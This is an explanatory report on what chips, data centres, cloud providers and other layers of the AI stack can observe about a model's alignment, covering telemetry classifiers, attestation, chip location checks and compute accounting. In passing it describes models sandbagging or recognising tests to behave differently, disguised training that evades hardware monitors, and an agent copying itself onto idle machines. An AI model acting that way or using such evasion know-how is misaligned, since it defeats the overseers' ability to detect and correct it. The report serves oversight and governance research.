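# What each layer of the AI stack can observe about a system's alignment

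## The layers, and what counts as evidence of alignment

The AI stack is the chain of hardware, software and services behind a product such as a chatbot or a coding agent. Different organisations run different parts, and each keeps its own records. Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend, including in untested situations. Developers, customers, regulators and outside researchers all have reasons to want evidence of alignment, and each works from the records they can access. This work is generally called oversight, which *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) defines as "the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties".

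*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) divides the stack into ten layers, from physical hardware to policy and regulation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) organises technical AI governance around four targets: data, compute, models and deployment. Six layers are enough to describe who can observe what, because records pass from one party to another at roughly six points: chips, data centres, the training pipeline, the weights, the API and the application.

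### From chip to finished product

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a financial advisory firm that builds an assistant on another company's language model. The assistant reads customers' histories, consults a store of documents and can carry out transactions, subject to policy checks. By the time a client types a question, the model inside the assistant has passed through all six layers.

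The stack starts with chips, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic of training. One company designs them, and the servers' owner operates them. Their sensors and counters produce telemetry, which is readings of the hardware's state. Perrier lists voltage, clock speed, temperature, power draw, error rates, memory bandwidth and operations per second. None of these readings shows what the numbers being multiplied mean.

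A large model needs thousands of chips in a data centre, which a cloud company or the developer itself runs. The operator knows who rented which machines and for how long, how much power they drew and how much traffic crossed the network. Its system software also records processor load, memory use and which programs ran. The developer often keeps matching records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists "compute accounting records" among those auditors might ask for, covering allocation logs, training runs and a comparison of declared with logged use.

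The training pipeline is the developer's software for feeding data to the model, scoring its answers and adjusting it. It is the lowest layer with records about what the model is learning. These records include the data, the settings of the run, curves of the model's error over time and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that, with the architecture, make up the model. Developers usually keep the weights secret, though some publish them. When the model processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which disappear almost immediately. Dehghantanha and Homayoun place them among the most short-lived evidence an investigator could want. Anyone who has the weights and the exact input can compute the activations again.

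The advisory firm never receives the model's weights. Its software sends text to the model and gets text back through an interface called an API. The provider can log the prompts, the replies, the time, the account and the model version. The firm, as deployer, builds the application by adding standing instructions to the model, the document store, the transaction tool and the checks on that tool. Only the firm has the full log of what the assistant looked up and which transactions it made, along with the complaints that follow.

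A single company may run several layers. A developer that owns its data centres and the servers in them, and sells its own chatbot, holds the records of all six layers.

### Five things an overseer may want to know

An overseer may ask how much computing a system used, which engineers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Capability is what the system can do when it tries. Behaviour is what it does in a given case. Deception is conduct by which a system leads people to believe something false about its actions, abilities or aims. Misuse is harmful use of the system by a person, whether or not the system is aligned. (Brundage and colleagues draw misuse wider, to take in any use outside a system's intended purpose, malicious or not.)

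The model behind the financial assistant may have all the skill needed to write a persuasive fraud but never write one, in which case it is capable and, so far, harmless. If a client asks for help with a warm letter to an elderly aunt about her savings, conceals a plan to rob her, and gets a good letter from the assistant, this is misuse of an aligned system, because the assistant did what its developer intended and its user asked for.

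The reverse confusion is more troublesome. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's story, the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product over several weeks and eventually triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. They list several plausible causes: tampered training data, a corrupted entry in the document store, an attacker's instructions hidden in text that the assistant read, an update to the model, or weak checks on the transaction tool. In some of these cases the model itself has gone wrong, while in others an outsider has misused a sound model. The clients' experience is the same either way, so even a complete record of behaviour could fail to show whether the model is aligned.

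### Why alignment is harder to observe than the rest

An observer can in principle measure how much computing a system uses. Capability is harder to measure. One success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure is only weak evidence that it lacks one, since the model may be performing below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Misuse is an act that a particular person commits at a particular time. Deception is harder to observe because it requires comparing a record of what the system led people to believe with a record of what was true.

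Alignment is a disposition, so it includes what a system would do in situations that have not arisen, which nobody can log. Every observation that bears on it is therefore either a sample of the system's behavior or a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that can't be measured.

Sampling is an accepted method in other fields, but it has problems as evidence of alignment. If an evaluator drew 3,000 conversations at random from real use and found no misconduct, ordinary statistics would put the true rate of misconduct below about one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. That inference holds only if the sample resembles the situations that matter, including rare and future ones, and the system behaves in the test as it does elsewhere.

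Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, works out what follows when the second condition fails. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all possible histories of interaction with a system. A test $E$ reaches only a finite part of it, $\mathcal{H}_E$. A hypothesis $\theta$ about the system's alignment specifies how it acts across the whole of $\mathcal{H}$, and it yields a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$: the probability of action $a$ given the history $h$ and any further information $z$ that the system has at that moment. Two hypotheses $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are indistinguishable under the test if they give every possible set of test results $D$ the same probability:

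$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad \text{for all } D \in \mathcal{D}_E$$

They may differ without limit outside $\mathcal{H}_E$. This is a problem when $z$ carries some information about whether a test is under way, because the system can then follow one policy in tests and another in use. Good results show that the system belongs to the class of systems that comply when tested, but not which member of that class it is. The argument applies both to a model that games the test and to a brittle one that happens to behave well on test-like inputs, since their test results look the same.

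Mathematically, this result is close to a restatement of its assumptions, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as conditional. It applies to systems flexible enough to behave one way in tests and another in ordinary use, and to evaluators who see only behaviour. Tests can still find failures and establish bounds on behaviour within the range tested. The result matters in practice only if real models can tell tests from ordinary use, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that they now often can.

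Measurement has also lagged because evaluators have mostly built instruments for capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. More ability never hurts on a test of ability, but a tendency such as caution can be too weak or too strong for the task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes the lag to the lack of a formal model for this and proposes one, in which each test item has a lower and an upper bound, and a system whose tendency falls between them should succeed. The model makes tendencies easier to score, but it doesn't settle whether a score carries over to circumstances unlike the test. For the most serious case, loss of human control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still finds too little evidence to say whether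 or how today's capabilities and propensities would lead to it.

### Direct evidence, proxies and self-report

Direct evidence is a record of the thing in question. For example, the firm's transaction log is direct evidence that the assistant moved a client's money. A record can also be a proxy for something else. A power meter measures electricity directly, and its reading is a fair proxy for the amount of computing used and a poor one for capability, but it doesn't indicate whether the resulting model gives honest advice.

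A self-report is a statement by the party whose conduct is in doubt, which may be the developer or a model asked about its own aims. Brundage and colleagues include signed management statements among the materials an audit can use, but they grade audits partly by how little the audits have to rely on them. Self-reports are often true, and a developer knows things that no outsider does. But an honest party and a dishonest one can produce the same words, so the value of a self-report depends on what else someone can check it against.

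Once investigators have ruled out tampering and misuse, a single harmful act is direct evidence that a system's conduct departs from what people intended, but no number of good acts is direct evidence that it does not. Most claims that a model is aligned therefore rest on proxies, samples and some self-report, and it is reasonable to ask how the proxy could look good even if the model were misaligned.

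### Four surfaces for oversight

Researchers who look for signs of misalignment have only a few places to look. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced models, names four "oversight surfaces" in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which also forecasts that oversight will weaken unless developers act to preserve it:

- Internal activations, the numbers that a model computes as it works. Reading them takes the weights, or an interface that someone with the weights has built.
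- Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, the text that a model produces while working out an answer. The provider can read it and may or may not pass it on.
- External actions, meaning what the system does to the world: the files it changes, the messages it sends, the money it moves. The deployer usually has the best record.
- Communication between agents, the messages that AI systems exchange when several of them share a task. The record may lie scattered across firms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that planning and deliberation spread over many agents, so that no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning.

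The operator of a chip or data centre cannot, in that role, see any of the four. The activations sit in the chip's memory and the messages cross the data centre's network, but the operator's instruments record only power use, running time and traffic volume. To turn the contents of memory into evidence about a model, the operator would need the weights, the software and usually the customer's consent, and would then be using another layer's access. A cloud company that also sells a model can read the model's replies, but it does so as an API provider.

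### Degrees of access

A layer is a place where records arise. Access is how much a particular person may read of them, and here the usual vocabulary comes from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out four kinds:

| Access | What the holder can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Put inputs of their own design to the system and study the outputs |
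| Grey-box | The same, with limited sight of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities the model gives to possible next words |
| White-box | Inspect everything inside the model, including weights and activations, and retrain it |
| Outside-the-box | Read about the model's making and use: code, documentation, training data, deployment details, internal test results |

Outside-the-box access is independent of how much access a person has to the model itself. Someone may have the weights but know nothing about the training data, or may have read every internal report without querying the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes "model access" from "model information", and treats the time allowed for testing as a further dimension.

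Black-box access is the weakest of these, but it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit, which a document describing that system cannot do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have it as a minimum for this reason. Black-box access has the limit already discussed in Santos-Grueiro's argument. Casper and colleagues add a more practical limit, which is that the tester cannot separate the model from the filters around it. A refusal may come from the model's own disposition or from software that blocks certain words.

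Papers use the access terms differently, especially "grey-box". Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for the position of a deployer, who has logs, standing instructions and records of tool use but can't see the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues allow that a black-box tester may see the model's written reasoning, while Brundage and colleagues class that access as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues count training data as white-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as outside-the-box access. Readers therefore can't tell what auditors saw if an audit report says only that access was "grey-box".

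In the financial assistant case, the deploying firm can check its logs against the document store for a corrupted entry. The model's provider can test whether tampered training data explains the behavior. A regulator who arrives later with black-box access must infer the cause from the harmful outputs, with much less confidence.

### What an alarm is worth

Much oversight takes the form of a detector that raises an alarm, whether it scans chip telemetry for undeclared training or conversations for fraud. Three numbers determine how far to trust it. The detection rate $d$ is the share of real cases that it flags; the rest are false negatives. The false-positive rate $f$ is the share of innocent cases that it flags by mistake. The base rate $b$ is the share of all cases that are real. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are true is

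$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When a detector looks for rare events, the share of its alarms that are true depends mainly on its false-positive rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider scans a million conversations and 100 of them involve fraud. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 0.9% of its alarms are true. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase that share only to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% instead would increase it to about 47%.

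The formula applies to misaligned models as well as to fraudulent conversations, but its inputs are much harder to obtain. Nobody knows the base rate of misalignment among advanced models. To measure a detection rate, researchers need models they already know to be misaligned, and for hidden misalignment they mostly have to create these by training models to misbehave. They can then only guess how well a detector would work on a model that became misaligned by accident, and the quality of that guess depends on how closely the artificial case resembles the natural one.

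## Chips: what work is running, how much and where

Manufacturers build sensors into chips to keep the hardware working properly. AI governance researchers are interested in the telemetry from these sensors because training a large model requires running many chips for a long time, and a running chip has measurable effects whether or not its operator reports them.

### Why training leaves a physical trace

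A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the chip multiplies each token's activations by the model's weights, layer by layer, to produce a prediction. This takes about $2N$ FLOP per token in a model with $N$ weights, because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. Inference, which means running a finished model, consists only of forward passes.

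Training starts with the same forward pass. The software then compares the prediction with the right answer and works back through the layers, computing how a small change in each weight would alter the error. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because each layer now needs two matrix multiplications instead of one. One gives the effect of the layer's own weights, and the other carries the error down to the layer below. For each token, then, training costs about

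$$2N + 4N = 6N \ \text{FLOP},$$

or three times what inference costs on the same text. Finally comes the optimiser update, in which the software uses these results to adjust the weights. The update involves little arithmetic but moves a great deal of data in and out of memory, so the chip draws less power while it lasts. Training repeats this cycle thousands of times, and the repetition gives it a rhythm that inference lacks.

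The pattern of a chip's activity over time is a better sign of training than how hard the chip is working. A chip that serves many users at once can work as hard as one that is training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of chip. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was typical of training, so a simple threshold on that ratio would have wrongly flagged them.

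### Telling training from other work

Workload classification uses outside signals to infer what kind of job a chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier on nine readings that chips from Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, already provide: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic to and from the host computer. They took each reading once a second, which puts no measurable load on the chip.

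The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs, and 185 runs of other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific simulation. The classifier takes 30 seconds of readings at a time and reduces them to 166 features, including averages, spreads and measures of how regularly a signal repeats. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then estimates the probability that the chip is training.

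The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. It also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was right more than 99% of the time, whichever model they left out. This is encouraging for regulators, who could not collect examples from every new chip before it went on sale.

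All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. The operator usually controls the software that collects them, so an operator with something to hide could report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and say that, besides a classifier, a working system would need a protected way of reading the counters, a signed channel to carry the readings, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

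Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identify workloads from the current a chip draws, without relying on the operator's software. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded five-second traces at ten million samples a second. Their 930 traces cover 17 openly published language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The optimiser update was the most recognisable part of training. Most of the useful signal lay below about 20 kilohertz, and downsampling the recordings 256-fold made little difference, which suggests that a much cheaper instrument might be enough.

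The probe can be used without trusting the operator's software, but somebody has to install it, and someone would probably have to remain on site to make sure it stays in place. Gargiulo and Kulp arranged the work so that every training trace contained at least one complete optimiser update, which made detection easier. Their accuracy figure therefore doesn't cover runs in which a five-second recording might contain no complete update.

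Deliberate disguise lowers detection, sometimes to about half. Rahman and Tajdari report average detection of 92.2% and a worst case of 42.6% on kinds of disguise their classifier had not seen. Gargiulo and Kulp report 48–88% for their hardest kind of disguise before they added a special rule for it.

Both experiments were far smaller than a leading developer's training run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp used a single GPU. Larger runs may well be easier to spot, since chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results, and Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs. But they did not test clusters of many machines, where the connections are different, or chips from makers other than Nvidia.

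### From error rates to alarms

Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 chips, 100 of which are covertly training a model. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, reading every chip once would produce about 99 true alarms ($100 \times 0.989$) and about 303 false ones ($9{,}900 \times 0.0306$), so about a quarter of the alarms would be true. If the covert operator used the disguise that is hardest to detect, true alarms would fall to about 43, while false alarms would stay at about 303.

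Taking more readings reduces false alarms only to the extent that errors don't recur from one reading to the next. If errors were independent, a regulator who acted only on two alarms in a row would get about 98 true alarms and 9 false ones, so 91% of alarms would be true. But an innocent job that resembles training for 30 seconds will probably still resemble it a minute later, and then the second reading will be wrong too.

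Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that this happens. When they lengthened the window from 15 seconds to two minutes, accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0%. If passing noise had caused most of the errors, the longer window should have removed more of them.

Repeated readings help rule out false alarms when their errors are independent. A regulator can take another reading after the chip has moved on to a different job, or check the alarm with a different instrument, such as a current probe. A large training run synchronises many chips, so 100 simultaneous alarms from one hall are stronger evidence of training than 300 scattered across a country. However, one customer running an unusual but innocent program on several hundred chips could also produce such a cluster. The regulator can also raise the classifier's probability threshold for an alarm, but it will then miss more training.

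Even a correct alarm shows only that chips are being used for training, which is the intended use of many of them. It is evidence of a problem when the operator has declared that those chips are not used for training. The declaration most relevant to alignment would be that a group of chips only serves a model that evaluators have already tested. Training on those chips could mean that someone is altering the model, in which case the earlier test results might no longer apply.

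### Counting the arithmetic

A classifier identifies the type of work a chip is running, and a meter measures how much of it there is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several things a chip could count, many of which modern GPUs already track: uses of the arithmetic units, energy, clock cycles, and data moved to memory or to other chips. The paper cites James Petrie, a specialist in computing security, who argues that if there is only one meter, it should count clock cycles, because they are fairly easy to count and hard to tamper with.

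Clock cycles give a ceiling. If chip $i$ has run for $n_i$ cycles and can do at most $k_i$ operations in each, the total computing $C$ satisfies

$$C \le \sum_i k_i n_i .$$

A thousand chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, can do at most about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in 30 days. If they were busy 40% of the time, which would not be unusual, they did about $10^{24}$. Counts of energy and memory traffic narrow the gap between the maximum and the true figure. They also make tampering harder, because someone who falsified one count would have to falsify the others to match.

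A count is useful to an outsider only if they can trust where it came from. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip signs its readings with a private cryptographic key that never leaves the chip. The verifier uses the matching public key to confirm that a reading came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way. Signed readings don't rule out other chips that the operator left off the list, so confirming a total also requires an inventory of the site.

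### Attestation

Hardware can also use the same keys to sign a statement about which code or model it is running, which is called attestation. Before a program starts, a protected part of the machine computes the program's hash, a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the file. The hardware signs the hash, and the verifier compares it with the hash of the version it expects, without having to see the file. O'Gara and colleagues propose extending this method to a model's history, so that a developer could prove that a training run used a certain dataset or left one out, and protected hardware might also let outsiders run tests without seeing the weights. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to do any of this across the many machines of a large training run.

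All of this depends on the key staying secret. The chip's owner has physical access to it and unlimited time, which makes it harder to protect than most computer systems. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider it possible for someone with physical access to extract the key, and propose identifying a chip by small quirks of its hardware instead. In small tests, their method recognised individual chips with up to 100% accuracy. The work is early, and the tests covered far fewer chips than the millions a registry would need to cover.

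### Where a chip is

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them. By one estimate, more than 450,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2024 and 2025. Regulators would therefore like to know where a chip is after its sale. GPS is poorly suited to this because its signals are weak inside data centres and can be faked. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), equipment costing about $200 can fake them.

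The favoured alternative measures delay. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known address, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of $t$ milliseconds puts the chip at a distance of

$$D \le 300 \times \frac{t}{2} \ \text{km}.$$

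A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 1,500 km of the server. If the signal went by fibre all the way, the limit drops to about 1,000 km, because light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond. With several servers, the chip must lie where the circles around them, each drawn at that server's distance limit, all overlap.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because internet traffic takes roundabout routes. IAPS gives the example of Seoul, where a signal takes about as long to go to Shanghai and back as to Bratislava and back, although Bratislava is about nine times further away. In IAPS's trials with real timings, strict limits often failed to confirm chips that were where they should be, perhaps in more than half of cases. Using servers close to the declared site reduces the problem. *Mechanisms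 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates such checks as highly feasible but relatively imprecise.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that location verification would cost under $1 million for the chip's software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of servers. Developers have already built a rough prototype for Nvidia's H100, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that it used ordinary rented cloud servers as reference points. Nvidia is developing its own version with its own servers, so the seller of the chips would hold the timing records. The checks can't begin until a chip is installed and connected to a network, and Avellar and Grunewald note that a chip that goes missing in a warehouse or on a ship gives no signal.

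*Tracking AI Chips*, published in October 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compares physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. It assesses whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspection and delay-based checks met all four criteria. In simulations of more than ten million scenarios with different assumptions, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, adds in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, his summary for Tavenner, that delay-based checks have serious limitations. The paper recommends supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results.

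In inspection by post, a regulator picks a serial number at random and gives the owner a day or two to send in that chip. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, while CSET's researchers find it insufficiently secure. Both groups favor delay-based checks, which could also meet the terms of the Chip Security Act, a US bill on exported chips. A determined and well-funded owner can still distort the results of these checks, and IAPS expects them to deter most smugglers but not to stop a state.

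A chip's location is mainly useful to AI regulators for determining which country's law applies and where to send an inspector. It gives no information about what the chip is computing.

### Same operations, different aims

Suppose one model reports its mistakes honestly and another, with the same architecture but different weights, conceals them. In each layer, the chip multiplies the activations by an $m \times n$ matrix of weights, which takes about $2mn$ FLOP per token whatever the values of the weights. The two models therefore need the same amount of arithmetic, memory traffic and time per token. The readings that a workload classifier uses will also be the same, apart from noise.

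A deception detector built on those readings would flag the honest model as often as the deceptive one. Its detection rate $d$ would equal its false-positive rate $f$, and the formula for the share of alarms that are true would reduce to

$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + d\,(1-b)} = b .$$

The share of alarms that were true would equal the base rate, so the regulator would learn nothing from an alarm. The same problem arises in training, where a run that rewards candour and one that rewards concealment can differ only in their data and scores. The chip carries out the same forward passes, backward passes and updates for both.

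The physical signal contains some information about the weights, because transistors use energy when they switch, and how many of them switch depends on the numbers they are processing. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the architecture and weights of neural networks from physical emissions, and others that reconstructed users' text. Fine enough measurements can therefore leak content, which is a reason to be careful about who may install a fast probe and what they may record. But an observer who recovered a model's weights from emissions would still need a way to tell from them whether the model was honest. The nine slow readings in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment are not enough to recover the weights.

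A model's behavior can also change the chip's workload. A model that plots at length before it answers will produce more tokens, so the chip will run for longer. The same will happen when an honest model works on a hard question. Because the chip's readings don't include the question, the longer run time isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

The exception is misconduct that itself uses hardware, for which chip telemetry could give early warning. If an AI agent began an unauthorised training run, or set up a copy of itself on idle machines, a classifier might well flag the work, and the operator could compare it with the list of approved jobs. The operator would then need other records to find out whether a model or an employee had started the job, and why.

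Attestation of a named model shows more than telemetry because it establishes which weights are running. An evaluator may test one version of a model while the developer sells another, and a customer has little chance of noticing. If the hardware signs a hash of the weights and it matches the hash the evaluator recorded, the customer knows that the test results apply to the model in use. The same check would expose any later change to the weights.

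A match doesn't show that the evaluator's conclusion was right. If a model behaved well because it recognised the test, its hash will still match. Models with different aims will have different hashes, but the hashes don't indicate what those aims are. A harmless repair and a malicious change both produce a new hash. Attestation also covers only the files that somebody chose to measure. The financial firm's assistant could run on exactly the weights that an evaluator approved and still move a client's money without permission, because of a corrupted document or a badly guarded transaction tool that nobody measured.

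## Data centres and cloud providers: the scale of computing and who buys it

Training a large model can take tens of thousands of chips, and a company that puts that many in one place also needs a large power supply, cooling equipment and usually permits. Outsiders can see much of this and estimate how much computing the site could do, but they can rarely tell who is using it or for what. The cloud provider that rents out the machines knows its customers and their hours of use, but normally not their code or data.

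### Estimating capacity from outside

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find sites through news reports and satellite images, then look for details in commercial satellite imagery, permits and company statements. They use these details to estimate each site's IT power, meaning the electricity available to its computers, and then its computing capacity. In mid-2026 the database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the sites' total power is 20–50% higher, because cooling and other equipment also use electricity. Someone who knew only the size of a site's grid connection would therefore overestimate the power available to its chips.

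Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for from above. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that the massive chillers needed to remove it are hard to hide. According to TechSpot, Epoch's researchers count the cooling units around a building or on its roof, count and measure the fans, and use a model to estimate power demand. The estimate can vary by up to a factor of two depending on fan speed, which a photograph doesn't show. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch's published method doesn't explain how to analyse the images, which makes that step harder for others to repeat.

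The researchers then convert power into computing capacity. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, they mostly use a site's peak power and the energy efficiency of the most-sold chips, adjusting for the chips each company favours. They measure capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry updated in September 2026, gives a Google site in Nebraska 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. For late 2028 it projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Power would rise by two thirds while computing capacity rose more than fourfold, because newer chips do more computing per watt. An analyst who knew the site's power but assumed the wrong generation of chips could misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of nearly three.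 Epoch is more confident about the few sites whose owners have disclosed their chips, such as Colossus 1 and 2.

The Omaha entry names Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative. Many developers rent computing, so ownership is a poor guide to use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates the computing each developer uses separately from what it owns. Its example is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and rents some of its capacity from Google.

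Satellite analysis also works best on sites that nobody is trying to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because many smaller sites can increasingly work together as one.

### What a cloud provider's records contain

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several to find out what they record. Their findings fall into five groups:

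| Type of record | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Often |
| Billing | Hardware rented, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
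| The job itself | Code, data, training settings | Normally no | Not applicable |

Billing records are the most dependable of these because the provider creates them itself and has a commercial interest in getting them right. They may also be enough reason to ask whether a customer is planning a large training run, since a customer who rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network is much more likely than others to be doing so.

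The provider also knows how its machines are wired together, and so which ones could work on the same job. During training, the machines exchange data with one another in regular patterns and send little to the internet, whereas a model that serves the public receives questions and returns answers over it. These signs, combined with chip telemetry, can identify the type of work. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that sorted AI jobs by model architecture with 95% accuracy, but they warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggest asking large customers to declare what they are doing and then checking the declaration against the records.

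The name on an account doesn't always reveal who controls it. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers investigate the ultimate owners of their riskier customers, as banks do. Checking everyone who rents a server this way would be expensive, but very few customers can afford enough chips to train a frontier model.

A provider could tell in this way that a customer trained a large model in the spring, but not whether the training data was medical textbooks or examples of fraud. Providers promise not to look at customers' code and data unless they have to, either to keep the service running or to comply with the law. When a developer owns its data centres, no one outside the company holds even the billing records, and Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover these internal arrangements too.

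### Counting a training run

Compute accounting means estimating how much computing a customer has used. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed the job achieved. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for 30 days, or about $2.6 \times 10^6$ seconds. Each can do $10^{15}$ operations per second, roughly the capacity of an H100, and the job achieves 40% of that:

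$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2.6 \times 10^6 \approx 10^{26} \ \text{FLOP}.$$

The provider can get the number of chips and the rental time from its invoices, and the chips' speed from the manufacturer. Utilisation is uncertain, but assuming 100% gives a ceiling of $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The provider can refine this estimate with utilisation readings from the machines.

Even an exact total doesn't show how the customer used the chip-hours. The customer could have used all 72 million to train one model, to train ten smaller ones, or to serve a model to the public for a month. To tell which, the provider also needs some evidence about the type of work.

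A ceiling can still rule things out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scheme in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done, and inspectors check it, for example by rerunning some of the declared jobs. The operator then argues that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run. A site with 20,000 chips has about 175 million chip-hours in a year. If inspectors could account for 150 million of them, the remaining 25 million would allow at most $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, even at full speed, so the site could not have done a $10^{26}$ FLOP run by itself.

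A single provider may not see the whole training run, because a customer can use several providers. If five providers each supply a fifth of a $10^{26}$ FLOP run, each records $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and may not know that the others are involved. Heim and colleagues recommend watching the rate of computing as well as the total. This helps if the providers work in turn, since each still sees a customer with enough chips to finish a $10^{26}$ FLOP run in a month. It helps less if all five work at once and each supplies only 20,000 chips.

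Sites that train a model together have to exchange results, and providers already meter the data entering and leaving their networks. But each provider sees only its own end of the traffic, and using several providers isn't suspicious in itself. Anthropic, for example, has worked with both Amazon and Google. Somebody would have to combine the providers' records, which requires providers to report in the same format and to identify customers well enough to recognise one company under two names. If the providers are in different countries, their governments would also have to cooperate.

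### How much capability a given amount of computing buys

Regulators have used training computing as a proxy for capability, and several legal thresholds are based on it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 4 December 2026) gives reason to doubt how well the proxy works. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under $10^{26}$ FLOP in training, and that public estimates of their training computing had typically been too high.

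One of those estimates came from Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov responded to the disclosure by roughly halving his estimate of the hardware involved, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Hardware is hard to estimate from FLOP partly because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so the same count of operations can take half the chip time or less, depending on the number format the developer chose. Outsiders had made a similar mistake before. In a note that Willison (2025) published, a writer reported hearing from Anthropic that an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, was not a $10^{26}$ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

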